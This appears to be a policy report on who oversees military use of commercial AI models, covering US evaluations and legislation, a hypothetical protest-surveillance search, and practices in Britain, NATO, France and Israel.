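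Such tests show what a model can do on the chosen tasks with a certain amount of time and computing power. They can miss abilities that nobody thought to test. For example, outside testers working through a standard list of hacking exercises could easily have overlooked the weaknesses in cryptography that company researchers found in unreleased models. A state with hundreds of skilled hackers and a year to experiment will also probably get more out of a model than a small team with a few weeks.

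Testers don't need an agreement to study open-weight models. They can download the same Zhipu or DeepSeek model that the Chinese military can, and study it for as long as they like. This is the most direct way to learn about an adversary's tools, but it doesn't work for models that Chinese companies keep to themselves. The House committees noted that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

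Some tests of AI models have to be secret. A supplier can't tell whether its model has correctly answered a question about nuclear warhead design, because the correct answer is classified. Since 2024, specialists from the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the US nuclear stockpile, have tested Anthropic's model Claude for this kind of risk. They can tell Anthropic that an answer is dangerous without explaining the physics, and they have worked with the company on a filter for nuclear questions. Classified cyber tests can also use attack methods that an agency doesn't want to reveal.

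However, outsiders can't check the results. Cyber testing also creates a conflict of interest, because an agency that tests a model's ability to break into computers learns both what to defend against and which attacks would work for its own spies.

Companies can also pay for outside checks. Six of them signed a White House accord with voluntary safety commitments on 29 September 2026 (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, reported that they had since agreed to hire external safety auditors by 31 December. An auditor with good access could learn much more than a visiting tester. But a company that chooses and pays its auditor may be able to avoid a demanding one.

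Congress is considering stronger arrangements. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), from the AI policy publication Transformer, compares three proposals, none of which is law. They are Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, which is still a discussion draft. Each would set up government evaluations, create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would also require approval before a company released an advanced model, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies.

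Evaluators who work inside a company could see unreleased models that it uses internally, including the kind that found the cryptographic weaknesses. They could also notice when managers overrule a safety team. They would learn much less about what happens after delivery, because the most sensitive military use takes place on networks the company can't see. After years in the same offices, they may also become reluctant to embarrass the company. Another weakness of the SAFE AI Act is that most of its measures would take 18 months to start, while Zhipu reportedly needed less than a third of that time to match Mythos.

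### Amodei's case for arming democracies

Dario Amodei heads Anthropic, the company that refused the Pentagon's clause, but he strongly supports military AI. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 while Anthropic and the Pentagon were still negotiating, he argues that a country with much more powerful AI than its rivals could consistently outsmart them, and that only comparably powerful AI could defend against it. He ranks the Chinese Communist Party as the greatest danger because it combines strong AI companies with an autocratic government and an existing surveillance state. He wants the United States to stop selling it advanced chips and democracies to have AI for defence and intelligence.

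Amodei would arm democracies with AI, but "carefully and within limits", because AI could replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to repress their own people. He proposes using AI for national defence in every way except those "which would make us more like our autocratic adversaries".

He considers domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely illegitimate, and he doesn't think existing law is enough. For example, he writes that it would probably be constitutional for a government to record every conversation on public streets, and that AI could use the recordings to infer most citizens' loyalties. He would support new civil liberties legislation or even a constitutional amendment.

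Amodei is less strict about fully autonomous weapons and AI advice on strategy, since democracies could use both in legitimate defence. He mainly fears that a few people could command an army of drones without anyone else's cooperation. He suggests that branches of government other than the executive may need to oversee such weapons.

He also has a commercial interest. Anthropic sells models to the US government, and a ban on chip sales would hold back its Chinese competitors. He partly acknowledges this by listing AI companies, including his own, among the actors the public should watch. A bigger weakness is that his formula doesn't settle many practical cases. For example, democracies and autocracies both spy on foreigners and use informants at home. The formula works best for the clearest abuses, such as compiling a list of everyone who disagrees with the government.

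### Can secret knowledge of a weakness serve surveillance?

Amodei's essay also gives a good reason to doubt that knowing about a model's abilities is harmless. He expects sufficiently powerful AI to be able to break into almost any computer system and make sense of the communications it finds. A model supplied to defend networks could therefore be used for surveillance. A government might not even need the model to break encryption, because once officials know how to exploit a weakness, they can do it with ordinary software.

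The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) argues, in response to the December announcement, that knowledge of where the internet's cryptography fails is becoming the "private holding" of two companies and the officials they consult. Those officials have mixed duties. The NSA protects American networks but also spies on foreign ones. Agencies may also have stored encrypted messages they couldn't read at the time, and switching to new encryption would not protect those messages.

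The usual answer is a rule on disclosure. When a US agency learns of an unknown software flaw, officials from several departments weigh whether to tell the manufacturer or keep the flaw for intelligence work. This procedure, called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, has had a public charter since 2017. It includes departments such as Commerce and Treasury, which have less to gain from spying, and it favours disclosure in most cases. The WannaCry attack, also in 2017, showed the danger of secrecy. Attackers disrupted British hospitals using a leaked NSA exploit for a Windows flaw that the agency had long kept to itself.

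The process has serious limits as a protection for citizens. It is executive policy, so a president can change it without Congress, and agreements with private companies can restrict what the government discloses. Outsiders also see very little of its results. The intelligence agencies reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 financial year but did not say how many they kept.

It also suits software better than mathematics. Microsoft can repair a flaw in Windows and send out an update within weeks, but when a mathematical problem turns out to be easier than expected, everyone who relied on it has to switch to something else. Anthropic and OpenAI are hurrying their own switch but don't expect to finish until the first half of 2027. Publishing the method now would help attackers while most of the internet remained exposed, so the companies have a sound reason to withhold it.

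Some evidence suggests that the NSA didn't only want to exploit the weaknesses. It publicly urged people to stop using the affected methods, and an agency that only wanted to exploit them would have kept quiet. The United States also briefed Britain's cybersecurity agency, which confirmed that the discovery was new and valid, according to The Record's *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat* (2026). And because private companies found the weaknesses, the government can't easily keep them secret on its own.

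A disclosure rule for such cases could require the government to tell the public promptly which systems to replace, and the discoverers to publish the technical details once most users had switched. Until then, a court or congressional committee could check whether agencies were using the weakness to read Americans' messages. The December announcement did only part of this. The companies did not name any affected algorithm or say when they would publish their methods, and neither they nor the government announced any limit on intelligence agencies' use of the weakness in the meantime.

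## Who checks how the military uses these models?

Many US bodies have the power to investigate how the military uses AI, and several can read secret records. Hardly any of them would discover a misuse on their own, because they depend on a complaint, a leak or a report from the military. Since January 2025 the Trump administration has dismissed some of the officials who would act on such information. Congress spent much of 2026 working on limits for military AI in its annual defence bill, but on 8 December the two chambers introduced competing versions, and neither is law.

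### An invented misuse

Suppose demonstrators against the Iran war have twice blocked the road to a military base near a large city. The base's headquarters has already bought six months of phone location data from a broker. An analyst loads it onto a classified network and asks a language model to list every phone that was at three protests, infer where each owner lives and works, and write a paragraph on each person. Within a few hours, the analyst has profiles of 4,000 Americans.

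The Pentagon's manual forbids collecting information about Americans solely to monitor protected speech. The analyst could answer that the purpose was to protect the base, and that might be true for the few people who blocked the road. This example assumes that the real purpose was to identify the protesters, so the search broke the rules.

The first people who could object to a search are the colleagues in the room with the person running it. Pentagon staff must report "questionable intelligence activities", and their reports go to a senior oversight official and eventually to a White House board. This works if a colleague notices and the commander didn't ask for the search. The supplier might also notice if it runs its own filters on the network, as OpenAI says it does, but Anthropic couldn't have seen anything.

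### Military lawyers and inspectors general

Judge advocates, the military's uniformed lawyers, advise commanders on targets, detention and the rules for intelligence work. They can hold the clearances to see almost anything their unit does, and federal law bars Pentagon officials from interfering with the independent advice of each service's top lawyer. But the commander makes the decision, and a lawyer will seldom hear about a particular prompt unless someone asks for advice on it.

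Hegseth dismissed the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force in February 2025 and said he didn't want lawyers who acted as "roadblocks". That September the Pentagon approved lending up to 600 military lawyers to the Justice Department as temporary immigration judges. A captain in the base's legal office can still object to the protest search, but may be less willing to do so after the dismissals.

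The Pentagon's inspector general can demand nearly any record in the department, including the logs of a classified system. The defense secretary may block an investigation that touches on intelligence or operational plans if he decides national security requires it, but he must then give Congress his reasons. The NSA and the Pentagon's other main intelligence agencies have their own inspectors general. Inspectors general can't order a unit to stop what it is doing, but they can report to Congress and refer crimes to prosecutors.

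Trump dismissed the Pentagon's inspector general, Robert Storch, and more than a dozen other inspectors general in one night in January 2025. A federal judge later ruled that he had broken the law, which requires 30 days' notice to Congress, but she did not reinstate them. In September 2025 Hegseth told a gathering of generals that there would be "no more anonymous complaints". An analyst's colleagues may well not report a concern if they have to give their names.

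The office can still find fault with senior officials. In December 2025 it reported that Hegseth himself had broken Pentagon rules by using Signal, a commercial messaging app, to share details of a coming strike in Yemen. But the messages became public because another official had accidentally added a journalist to the chat, not because inspectors had found them in an audit.

### Auditors, the intelligence court and the privacy board

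The Government Accountability Office can audit classified programmes, and it has already criticised the type of agreement the Pentagon uses to buy frontier models. It mostly works on requests from Congress, and a full audit often takes a year or more. It is weakest on intelligence, because the president can withhold records of foreign intelligence activities from it. Gene Dodaro's 15-year term as its head ended in December 2025, and an acting head took over. The president chooses the permanent successor, with the Senate's consent.

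The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court has eleven federal judges, whom the chief justice selects. It is in better shape than most of the other bodies because the president can't fire its judges, and it can be harsh with agencies that break its orders. But it reviews only surveillance that legally requires its approval and reports of violations, and nobody needs its approval to buy a broker's data. If the analyst had instead used messages collected under Section 702, the court's rules would have applied, and the government might have had to report the search to the court.

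The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board was set up to handle similar questions. It reviews counterterrorism programmes for their effect on privacy, and its members can read classified documents. Trump dismissed its three Democratic members in January 2025, leaving one member on a five-seat board that needs three for a quorum. Two of the dismissed members sued and won in a district court, but the appeals court kept them out of office. It is unconfirmed whether the board has since regained a quorum. Even a full board would first have to decide whether a case such as a protest outside a base was related to terrorism.

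### Congress, the courts and the press

Congressional committees have the broadest powers. They can hold closed hearings, subpoena documents and cut off money. The law also requires the president to keep the two intelligence committees "fully and currently informed" of intelligence activities, including illegal ones.

In practice the committees know mainly what the Pentagon tells them. In October 2025 Hegseth ordered most of his staff to get approval from the department's legislative affairs office before talking to Congress. The majority party also controls subpoenas, so when the president's party runs the committee, the minority can do little more than write letters. By late October 2026 the Pentagon still hadn't published the Minab findings that lawmakers demanded in July.

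Judges can stop an unlawful programme, as Judge Lin's ruling for Anthropic showed, but somebody has to bring them a case, and the protesters don't know the profiles exist. If the military passed a name to the police, and the police then found their own evidence, a defendant might go through an entire trial without learning where the investigation began.

Reporters can publish within hours of getting a leak. The Freedom of Information Act is slower. It lets anyone request government records and sue if an agency refuses, but it exempts properly classified material, so it is more useful for obtaining contracts than prompts. The Intercept had to sue even to get the AI agreements, and the government blacked out important sections. In October 2025 most of the Pentagon press corps handed in their badges rather than accept Hegseth's new restrictions on reporting, so they now have fewer chance conversations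 with people who work there.

For the search of the protesters' phones, the realistic possibilities look roughly like this (the times are estimates):

| Body | What could alert it | When |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier | A filter it controls flags the prompt | The same day, or never |
| Unit's lawyer | Somebody asks for advice | Days, or never |
| Inspector general | A complaint, or an audit that happens to sample the logs | Weeks to years |
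| Intelligence committees | A report from the Pentagon, an inspector general or a whistleblower | Weeks to years |
| Government Accountability Office | A request from Congress, followed by an audit | A year or more after the request |
| Intelligence court | Nothing, because the search needs no court order | Probably never |
| Privacy board | A complaint or a news report | Not while it lacks a quorum |
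| Ordinary courts | A lawsuit or trial in which the search comes out | Years |
| Press | A leak, or a records request | Any time, or years |

The Defense Intelligence Agency, for example, had been buying phone data for two and a half years before questions from a senator's office led to the disclosure of the purchases.

A log of prompts would shorten most of these times if someone outside the unit regularly read a sample. This wouldn't take many people, because a reviewer who spent two minutes on each prompt could check about 240 in a working day, and software could pick out the ones that mention Americans.

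### Rules that a president can withdraw

The strongest written limits on military AI in recent years came from the White House. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI, and his administration published a framework with it that banned certain uses outright. Agencies could not use AI to:

- profile or track people solely because they exercised constitutional rights, such as free speech and assembly
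- unlawfully suppress free speech or the right to a lawyer
- unlawfully disadvantage people because of characteristics such as race, sex or religion
- infer a person's emotions without a lawful and justified reason
- infer a person's religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data alone
- estimate the civilian deaths from a planned strike without rigorous testing and trained human oversight
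- make the final decision on a person's immigration status
- issue intelligence reports based solely on AI output without warning the reader
- remove humans from steps critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons

The framework also named "high-impact" uses. Agencies could adopt these only after testing and a risk assessment, and had to list them in an annual inventory. Senior AI officials could waive those requirements in writing.

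The ban on tracking people for exercising their rights comes closest to covering the invented search. But it has the same gap as the Pentagon's manual: the word "solely" lets an analyst avoid the ban by also citing the safety of the base. Still, a lawyer could have shown that sentence to a commander, and an inspector could have used it as a standard.

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had called for the memorandum. Three days later he ordered officials to review everything done under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy. He did not revoke the memorandum by name that week, and its current status is unconfirmed.

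Civilian agencies have newer rules, issued by the White House budget office in April 2025, that require them to test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards and give people a way to appeal. The rules exempt national security systems, a legal category that covers intelligence work, command of military forces and equipment built into weapons, but not routine administration such as payroll. A chatbot that helps with travel claims on GenAI.mil may therefore face stricter civilian rules than a model that summarises intelligence about a target.

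A president can withdraw an executive rule by signing another document, without a vote or public comment. The memoranda that set such rules normally state that nobody can enforce them in court. The president may not have to announce the change either. In 2007 Senator Sheldon Whitehouse disclosed a secret Justice Department opinion that a president who departs from an executive order has simply modified or waived it. On that theory, a rule could stay on a government website long after officials stopped following it.

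A defense secretary can change the department's own rules almost as easily. Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 set up a board to waive requirements that are not in statute. A law passed in 2023 requires the secretary to tell the defense committees within 30 days if he changes Directive 3000.09, which covers autonomous weapons, but he doesn't need their consent.

### What the Senate committee wrote in June

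A statute lasts longer, and Congress usually sets military rules through the National Defense Authorization Act, which it passes every year. The Senate Armed Services Committee approved its version for fiscal 2027 by 18 to 9, according to Breaking Defense (2026). The bill would authorise more than a trillion dollars of spending and create a new combatant command for autonomous systems.

The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) gives the best account of the AI provisions. They would put into law the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment", which until now has rested on Directive 3000.09, and add some detail about what it means. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, step in or shut it down, and take manual control if it failed. The system would have to record the data and logic behind its choice of targets and give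 operators enough data to monitor it.

The committee also wanted a repository of incidents, including unintended behaviour and near misses. Aviation has a similar system, in which pilots report near collisions so that investigators can find patterns before people die. A single analyst who sees a model identify a missile launcher that isn't there may dismiss the error, but fifty reports of such errors by the same model would be hard to ignore.

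After Minab, records of target selection might have helped investigators trace which database entry led Maven to recommend the school and who looked at it afterwards. The rule would help in this way only if it covers decision support software as well as weapons that pick their own targets.

The committee assigned the Pentagon's operational test office to ensure that systems work "in realistic operational environments against adaptive adversaries". Yet the Pentagon has asked Congress to cut that office's budget by two-thirds, after it already lost staff in 2025. The committee's text would also ban AI from any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon, but not from choosing targets for one. Congress had already declared it policy in 2024 that AI should not weaken human control over nuclear decisions, and the ban would turn that policy into a prohibition.

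The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of military AI and largely endorsed autonomous weapons, which may help explain why the bill won Republican support. Most of the language came from a bill by two Democrats, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, and the Republican majority accepted it into the base text. The committee also took substantial parts of a bill by Senator Mark Kelly and Representative Suhas Subramanyam. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) describes Kelly's aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force.

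### Why a rival bill would reach the protest search

The Arms Control Association notes that the committee's text is less specific about domestic surveillance than the competing Democratic proposals. Most of the text's known provisions concern the use of force, and nobody used force on the protesters. In July, *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (Wilbanks and Chappell, 2026) also argued that the Senate's efforts left important gaps in the protection of civilians.

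Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's bill, the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*, goes much further. It would require the Pentagon to treat certain uses as "high-consequence", including support for lethal targeting, cyber operations outside the Pentagon's own systems, autonomous weapons and "domestic person-based analysis". It also defines "pattern-of-life analysis" as using data over time to infer the habits, movements, associations or routines of a person or group. The invented search fits that definition almost exactly.

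Before the military could use AI for a high-consequence purpose in a real mission, an official at least as senior as an under secretary or the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs would have to approve it in writing. The official would first have to ensure that the Pentagon had, as appropriate to the use:

- tested the system realistically
- completed a legal review
- written down its known weaknesses
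- set up logs good enough for a later investigation

The secretary would also have to notify both armed services committees 15 days before the first use, naming the accountable decision-makers. In extraordinary circumstances, he could instead notify them up to 48 hours after it.

Under such a law, Congress could have learned about AI analysis of people in the United States before any analyst tried it, rather than years later. But the law requires notice only for the first deployment of a category. If the Pentagon had properly approved AI to look for threats to its bases, a later search for protesters might not require a new notice, which would make the logs more important than the notice.

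Hegseth could also designate a political appointee as the approving official, such as Emil Michael, an under secretary. A written approval still has some value, because an inspector or a later Congress can see who gave it and when.

### The House version and the case against the limits

The House passed its version on 22 July by 216 votes to 212, largely along party lines (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*). The House Armed Services Committee's one-page summary, *FY27 NDAA*, lists autonomous systems among the technologies that the bill "accelerates" and mentions no limits on AI. The summary leaves out nearly all of the bill, so it is better evidence of the committee's priorities than of the bill's contents.

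*Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA* (Field, 2026) compared the House and Senate versions and found the House friendlier to industry and the Senate "more rigid" at times. Field also thought that both chambers were trying to check the Pentagon's power over policy, after public quarrels about the Iran war and the dismissal of senior officers. So a difference in how much the chambers trust Hegseth doesn't fully explain their split over AI.

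Hegseth set out the Pentagon's general case against restrictions in his January strategy, which predates the bill. He argued that moving too slowly is more dangerous than using AI that is imperfectly aligned with its users' aims, and he listed testing and certification among the obstacles to remove. Throughout its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon has also argued that existing law already protects Americans. Whether it formally objected to the committee's AI provisions is unconfirmed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, wrote to both armed services committees about the defence bill in October, but its position on these provisions is also unconfirmed.

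There are reasonable objections to the details. A drone that loses its radio link can't send monitoring data to an operator, and a strict supervision rule might ground it just when an enemy starts jamming. Records of how a system picks targets would be very useful to an enemy who stole them. Suppliers might have trouble recording the "logic" of a language model, because the explanation it writes for an answer may not match how it reached it. Drafters could deal with much of this by requiring records of the model's inputs, outputs and version, which a computer can record exactly.

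The objections are much weaker for searches of data about Americans, because an analyst at a desk doesn't depend on a radio link that can be jammed and usually has time to wait for approval.

### Two bills on one day

The Senate's version stalled on the floor on 14 July, when a motion to begin debate won 50 votes to 46 but needed 60, according to LegiScan's *US SB4784* (2026). The Democrats who blocked it were protesting against the Iran war, as ABC News' *Senate Democrats block $1 trillion defense bill in protest over Iran war* (2026) reported, so the vote is weak evidence of how much support there is for limits on AI. Negotiators from the two chambers kept talking in private. In October the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, was still urging them to include "robust guardrails" on military AI.

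On 8 December the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published what it called the "negotiated language" of the bill, which drew on its own June text and the version the House had passed. Within hours the two chambers introduced different bills. Politico, quoted in Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026), called this unprecedented and could not establish what caused the split. The "negotiated" text therefore has the backing of the Senate committee's leaders but not of the House.

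It is unconfirmed whether either December bill kept the June limits on AI. Most of those limits were based on a proposal by Reed, who released the Senate text with the committee's Republican chairman, Roger Wicker. Reed's role is some reason to expect that part of his language survived, though negotiators often give up provisions they favor.

The House bill, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes sections on the test office's deputy directors and annual reports, regional test hubs, and a trial of automated data security for AI systems. No section heading in its title on research and testing describes a limit on AI in weapons. This is weak evidence that the bill has no such limit, because the Senate committee did not put its own framework in that part of the June bill either.

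Cole (2026) reported in *Competing defense bills emerge* that the two chambers had not reached a compromise as of 9 December. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for more than six decades, so it will probably pass one eventually. But this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and supporters of any bill that hasn't passed by then, including Gillibrand's, will have to reintroduce it.

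## How do other countries handle military use of commercial AI?

Britain and NATO buy much of their military data and AI software from American companies. France has chosen a French supplier, partly to keep control of its own data and technology. Israel's military stored intercepted phone calls on an American company's cloud, and the company withdrew some of its services after journalists revealed this. None of the four is known to have an outside inspector who regularly reads what military users ask a model to do.

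| | Who supplies the software | Who can restrict its use | Who inspects it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | Palantir, Google and some smaller British firms | The ministry, suppliers through their contracts, and Washington through export controls | Ministry officials, Parliament and, for some surveillance, an independent commissioner |
| NATO | Palantir | Member states, and Washington through export controls | Allied officials and auditors |
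| France | Mistral AI | The ministry and French law | The ministry's AI agency and, for some surveillance, an independent commission |
| Israel | American cloud companies, plus models built in-house | The military, and any supplier that kept the right to | Military lawyers and a parliamentary committee |

### Britain's rules on dependable AI

Britain's main agreement with Palantir is worth £240.6 million and runs from April 2026 to March 2029, according to a notice from the UK Ministry of Defence (2025). It covers software for "critical strategic, tactical and live operational decision making" that also works with the Palantir systems of NATO and other allies. The ministry awarded the agreement without competition. Google Cloud (2025) announced a £400 million contract to run a "sovereign cloud" for the ministry, with access to newer AI and tighter control over data. It is unconfirmed which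 language models run on either system.

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually called JSP 936, sets the ministry's rules for using AI. It covers decision support as well as weapons, so it would apply to a British equivalent of Maven, a system largely outside the scope of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. It also covers language models used in personnel work, but not office tools such as Microsoft's Copilot where the risk is low.

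Officials give each use an ethical risk rating, which determines who must approve it. The part of the ministry running the project can approve minor and moderate risks. Major risks go to a ministry-wide committee, and the most serious go to the ministry's second most senior civil servant or occasionally to ministers.

The rating has a weakness, because officials base it on the risk that would remain if every safeguard worked as intended. If a targeting tool's main safeguard is a human reviewer, they assume the reviewer will do the job properly, but automation bias can lead reviewers to trust the tool too much.

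JSP 936 also says that when AI advises an operator, staff should identify other sources of information and where those came from. This might have helped at Minab, where people seem to have trusted an outdated database entry. A reviewer could then have noticed that the software and the check both relied on the same old record. But JSP 936 uses "must" for compulsory steps and only "should" for this one.

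Some of JSP 936's compulsory steps look impossible for a frontier model. For example, staff must document the origin of all the data used to train and test an AI system, which the suppliers of these models don't disclose. If applied strictly, this rule would exclude nearly all frontier models. The ministry's cover note describes the requirements as an "aiming point or ideal end state", and teams may adapt those they can't meet if they assess the extra risk. There is no public information on how often they do this for commercial language models.

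### Who checks the British ministry?

In the UK, the Ministry of Defence's use of AI is overseen mostly by its own staff. Each major part of the ministry has appointed a Responsible AI Senior Officer, the UK Defence Journal reported, and its board must send a yearly statement of ethical assurance to the ministry's second most senior civil servant. The evidence behind the statement must be auditable, which would help an outside auditor who asked for it. The ministry hasn't published the second part of JSP 936, its AI policy, which contains the toolkit for assessing risk.

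Britain has a stronger check on surveillance. Its three main intelligence agencies generally need a warrant reviewed by a senior judge to keep and search large sets of personal data, even if they bought the data. A lighter procedure covers data in which people have little expectation of privacy. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner's inspectors then examine how the agencies use these powers. American law has no equivalent rule for purchased phone records. However, the British rule doesn't cover similar datasets held by the armed forces.

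The British Parliament can question ministers about military contracts, but it needs to see the contracts first. British law gives departments 90 days to publish a contract or state why they are withholding it. In November, *MoD failed to publish £240m Palantir contract* (Amin, 2026) reported that the Ministry of Defence was more than six months late in publishing its agreement with Palantir. An official attributed the delay to an "admin error". Until the ministry publishes the contract, outsiders can't tell whether it lets Palantir object to any use of its software.

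*Revealed* (Amin and Geoghegan, 2026) found that Palantir also led a closed-door review of how the ministry buys software. The review recommended less paperwork and more extensions of existing contracts without competition. The ministry rejected only one of the 35 recommendations outright. Palantir stood to gain from its recommendations, though it is reasonable to ask an experienced supplier what slows down purchasing.

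### NATO buys Maven

NATO bought its own version of the Maven Smart System from Palantir in March 2025, for the headquarters that runs its military operations. The purchase was completed six months after NATO first stated its requirements, which is very fast for the alliance. NATO announced that the system would include language models but did not name them, so it is unconfirmed whether NATO's version ever used Claude, or whether it changed when the Pentagon removed Claude from the American version.

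Oversight is harder in an alliance of 32 countries. NATO has auditors, principles for the responsible use of AI, and a review board of national representatives, which JSP 936 describes as developing a certification standard. But it has no parliament that can demand records or cut off funding, and it is largely immune from lawsuits in its members' courts. If NATO staff misused the system, a national parliament could question its own government, which might know very little about the misuse.

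Individual NATO members also keep their own rules. JSP 936 requires British forces to apply UK legal and ethical standards to AI they use abroad, and accepts that a partner may use shared AI in ways British policy wouldn't allow. For example, a British officer at NATO headquarters might receive a list of targets that another country's staff produced with a model. The officer can check the targets but may not be able to check how that staff tested the model.

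### The cut-off in June 2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to stop Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig noted that Anthropic's other models stayed available and that the government was worried about a way to bypass the safeguards on Fable 5's cyber abilities.

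The order came just before a G7 summit, and Euronews' *Western fears over Trump's AI ‘kill switch’ become reality at G7* (2026) described the allies as unsettled. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained that officials had worked with the company to ensure the model's "alignment" with US interests (Fortune, 2026). This explanation is unlikely to have reassured foreign defence ministries, whose interests may differ from those of the US.

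Allies also depend on Washington for access to frontier AI. US officials decided which allies could use Mythos, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, could evaluate it (Stanciuc, *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, July 2026).

Reiners (2026) argues in *Washington Could Defuse Europe’s “Kill Switch” Fears* that the fear of a deliberate cut-off is overblown. He sees the order as a hasty reaction to a security problem, and says Washington could coerce allies in ways that would hurt American companies less. He is probably right about the motive, but losing a model during an operation would harm an army whether or not anyone intended it. Reiners also reports that the EU asked for a guarantee of future access to American chips and models and didn't get one.

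If a supplier cut off access to its model, the damage would depend on where the model runs. A model in the supplier's cloud would stop working. A copy on an isolated military network would keep working, but the supplier might no longer be able to update or repair it. A US supply chain designation could also affect an ally indirectly. If the Pentagon bars one company's model, Palantir might stop supporting that model in the software it sells abroad, and an ally could lose the model even if no order mentions allies.

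In June a British House of Commons committee called dependence on a few American providers a "clear vulnerability", according to Rowe's *MPs warn reliance on Palantir creates 'unacceptable point of weakness' in UK*. The government had told departments in March to favour British AI suppliers, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026). But the law firm Pinsent Masons reported that the government, citing national security, won't list which capabilities Britain needs to control itself.

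On 2 December, the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026) announced a more practical step, a £3.1 million contract with Arondite, a British company whose software will let the armed forces switch between models from different suppliers. The contract is worth about 1.3 per cent of the Palantir agreement. The software should make a cut-off less disruptive, as long as the replacement isn't another American model subject to the same order.

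### France chooses Mistral

France turned to a domestic supplier more than a year before the cut-off. Its armed forces ministry signed a memorandum with Mistral AI, a Paris company that builds language models, in March 2025, according to the ministry. A three-year framework agreement followed in December. It covers the armed services and several public bodies, including the atomic energy commission, Army Recognition reported.

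Mistral, quoted by Marchandon, said its models would run on France's own infrastructure, "ensuring full control over critical data and technologies". It will also fine-tune them for the ministry. If the ministry holds the models on its own computers, neither Mistral nor the US Commerce Department can switch them off. France still depends on foreign hardware, because Mistral, like most of its competitors, trains its models on American-designed Nvidia chips. A ban on new chips would not stop the current models from running, but it could delay or weaken later ones.

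Public accounts of the agreement don't show whether Mistral can prohibit particular uses. Even if it can, it may be unable to detect violations on a military network, as Anthropic was.

The ministry's AI agency, AMIAD, oversees the agreement. AMIAD's purpose is to bring AI into the armed forces, so it also has a reason to want the project to succeed. When the intelligence services request surveillance inside France, an independent commission advises the prime minister, who then decides. If the prime minister wants to go ahead against its advice, France's highest administrative court has to rule. This process limits what the services collect, but not necessarily what an analyst does with records the military already holds.

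### Unit 8200 and Microsoft

The clearest example of a supplier stopping a military customer is Microsoft's decision to end Israel's access to technology it used for mass surveillance. On 6 August 2025, The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian publication +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language site Local Call published a joint investigation of Unit 8200, the Israeli military's surveillance agency. They found that since 2022 the unit had used Microsoft's Azure cloud to store recordings of millions of phone calls by Palestinians in Gaza and the West Bank (Arab News, *Microsoft terminates Israel’s access to technology it used for mass surveillance*).

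According to eWeek's *Microsoft Restricts Israel Defense Ministry's Azure Access After Surveillance Report*, the unit intercepted the calls with its own equipment, stored them in a closed-off part of Azure and analysed the audio with AI. SC Media says the system could analyse millions of calls a day. At that scale, an agency can keep and search the calls of people who aren't suspected of anything.

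Israel's war with Hamas, which began in October 2023, gave it an obvious reason to intercept calls in Gaza. The war is a much weaker reason to store civilians' everyday calls, and the system was already running before the war.

After earlier press reports and staff protests, Microsoft reviewed its Israeli military work and announced in May 2025 that it had found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people in Gaza. The August investigation led to another review. On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of The Guardian's reporting and had disabled some cloud storage and AI services for a unit in Israel's defence ministry.

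Microsoft could do this because it ran the service and its standard terms already banned mass surveillance of civilians. Anthropic had a comparable ban in its Pentagon contract but couldn't switch off Claude on the classified network.

It is less encouraging that Microsoft relied partly on press reporting to learn of the surveillance. Its reviewers used the company's own financial records, internal documents and messages, and didn't open the customer's files because Microsoft promises its customers privacy. They found signs of heavy use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Smith thanked The Guardian, whose sources had information that Microsoft couldn't get without breaking that promise.

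The promise is good in most cases, since hospitals and law firms also use Azure and few people would want Microsoft employees reading their files. But Microsoft had at least some of the business records before August 2025. Without opening any recordings, it could have asked a military intelligence customer why it needed so much storage. A supplier that wants to enforce a ban on mass surveillance needs to look for such signs routinely, since a newspaper may never uncover the violation.

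The withdrawal also came too late for the recordings to be deleted. Unit 8200 appears to have moved the data out of the Netherlands within days of the investigation, and intelligence sources said the unit planned to transfer it to Amazon's cloud, according to reporting quoted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to The Guardian about this. Amnesty International noted that Microsoft continued to supply the defence ministry with other products.

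Amazon may have less freedom to object. In October 2025 The Guardian reported that Israel's cloud contract with Amazon and Google bars both companies from cutting off the government, even for a use that breaks their ordinary terms. If so, Israel already had by contract what the Pentagon later demanded from Anthropic. Microsoft's decision probably made the surveillance more expensive and embarrassing for a while, but there is no public evidence that the decision stopped it.

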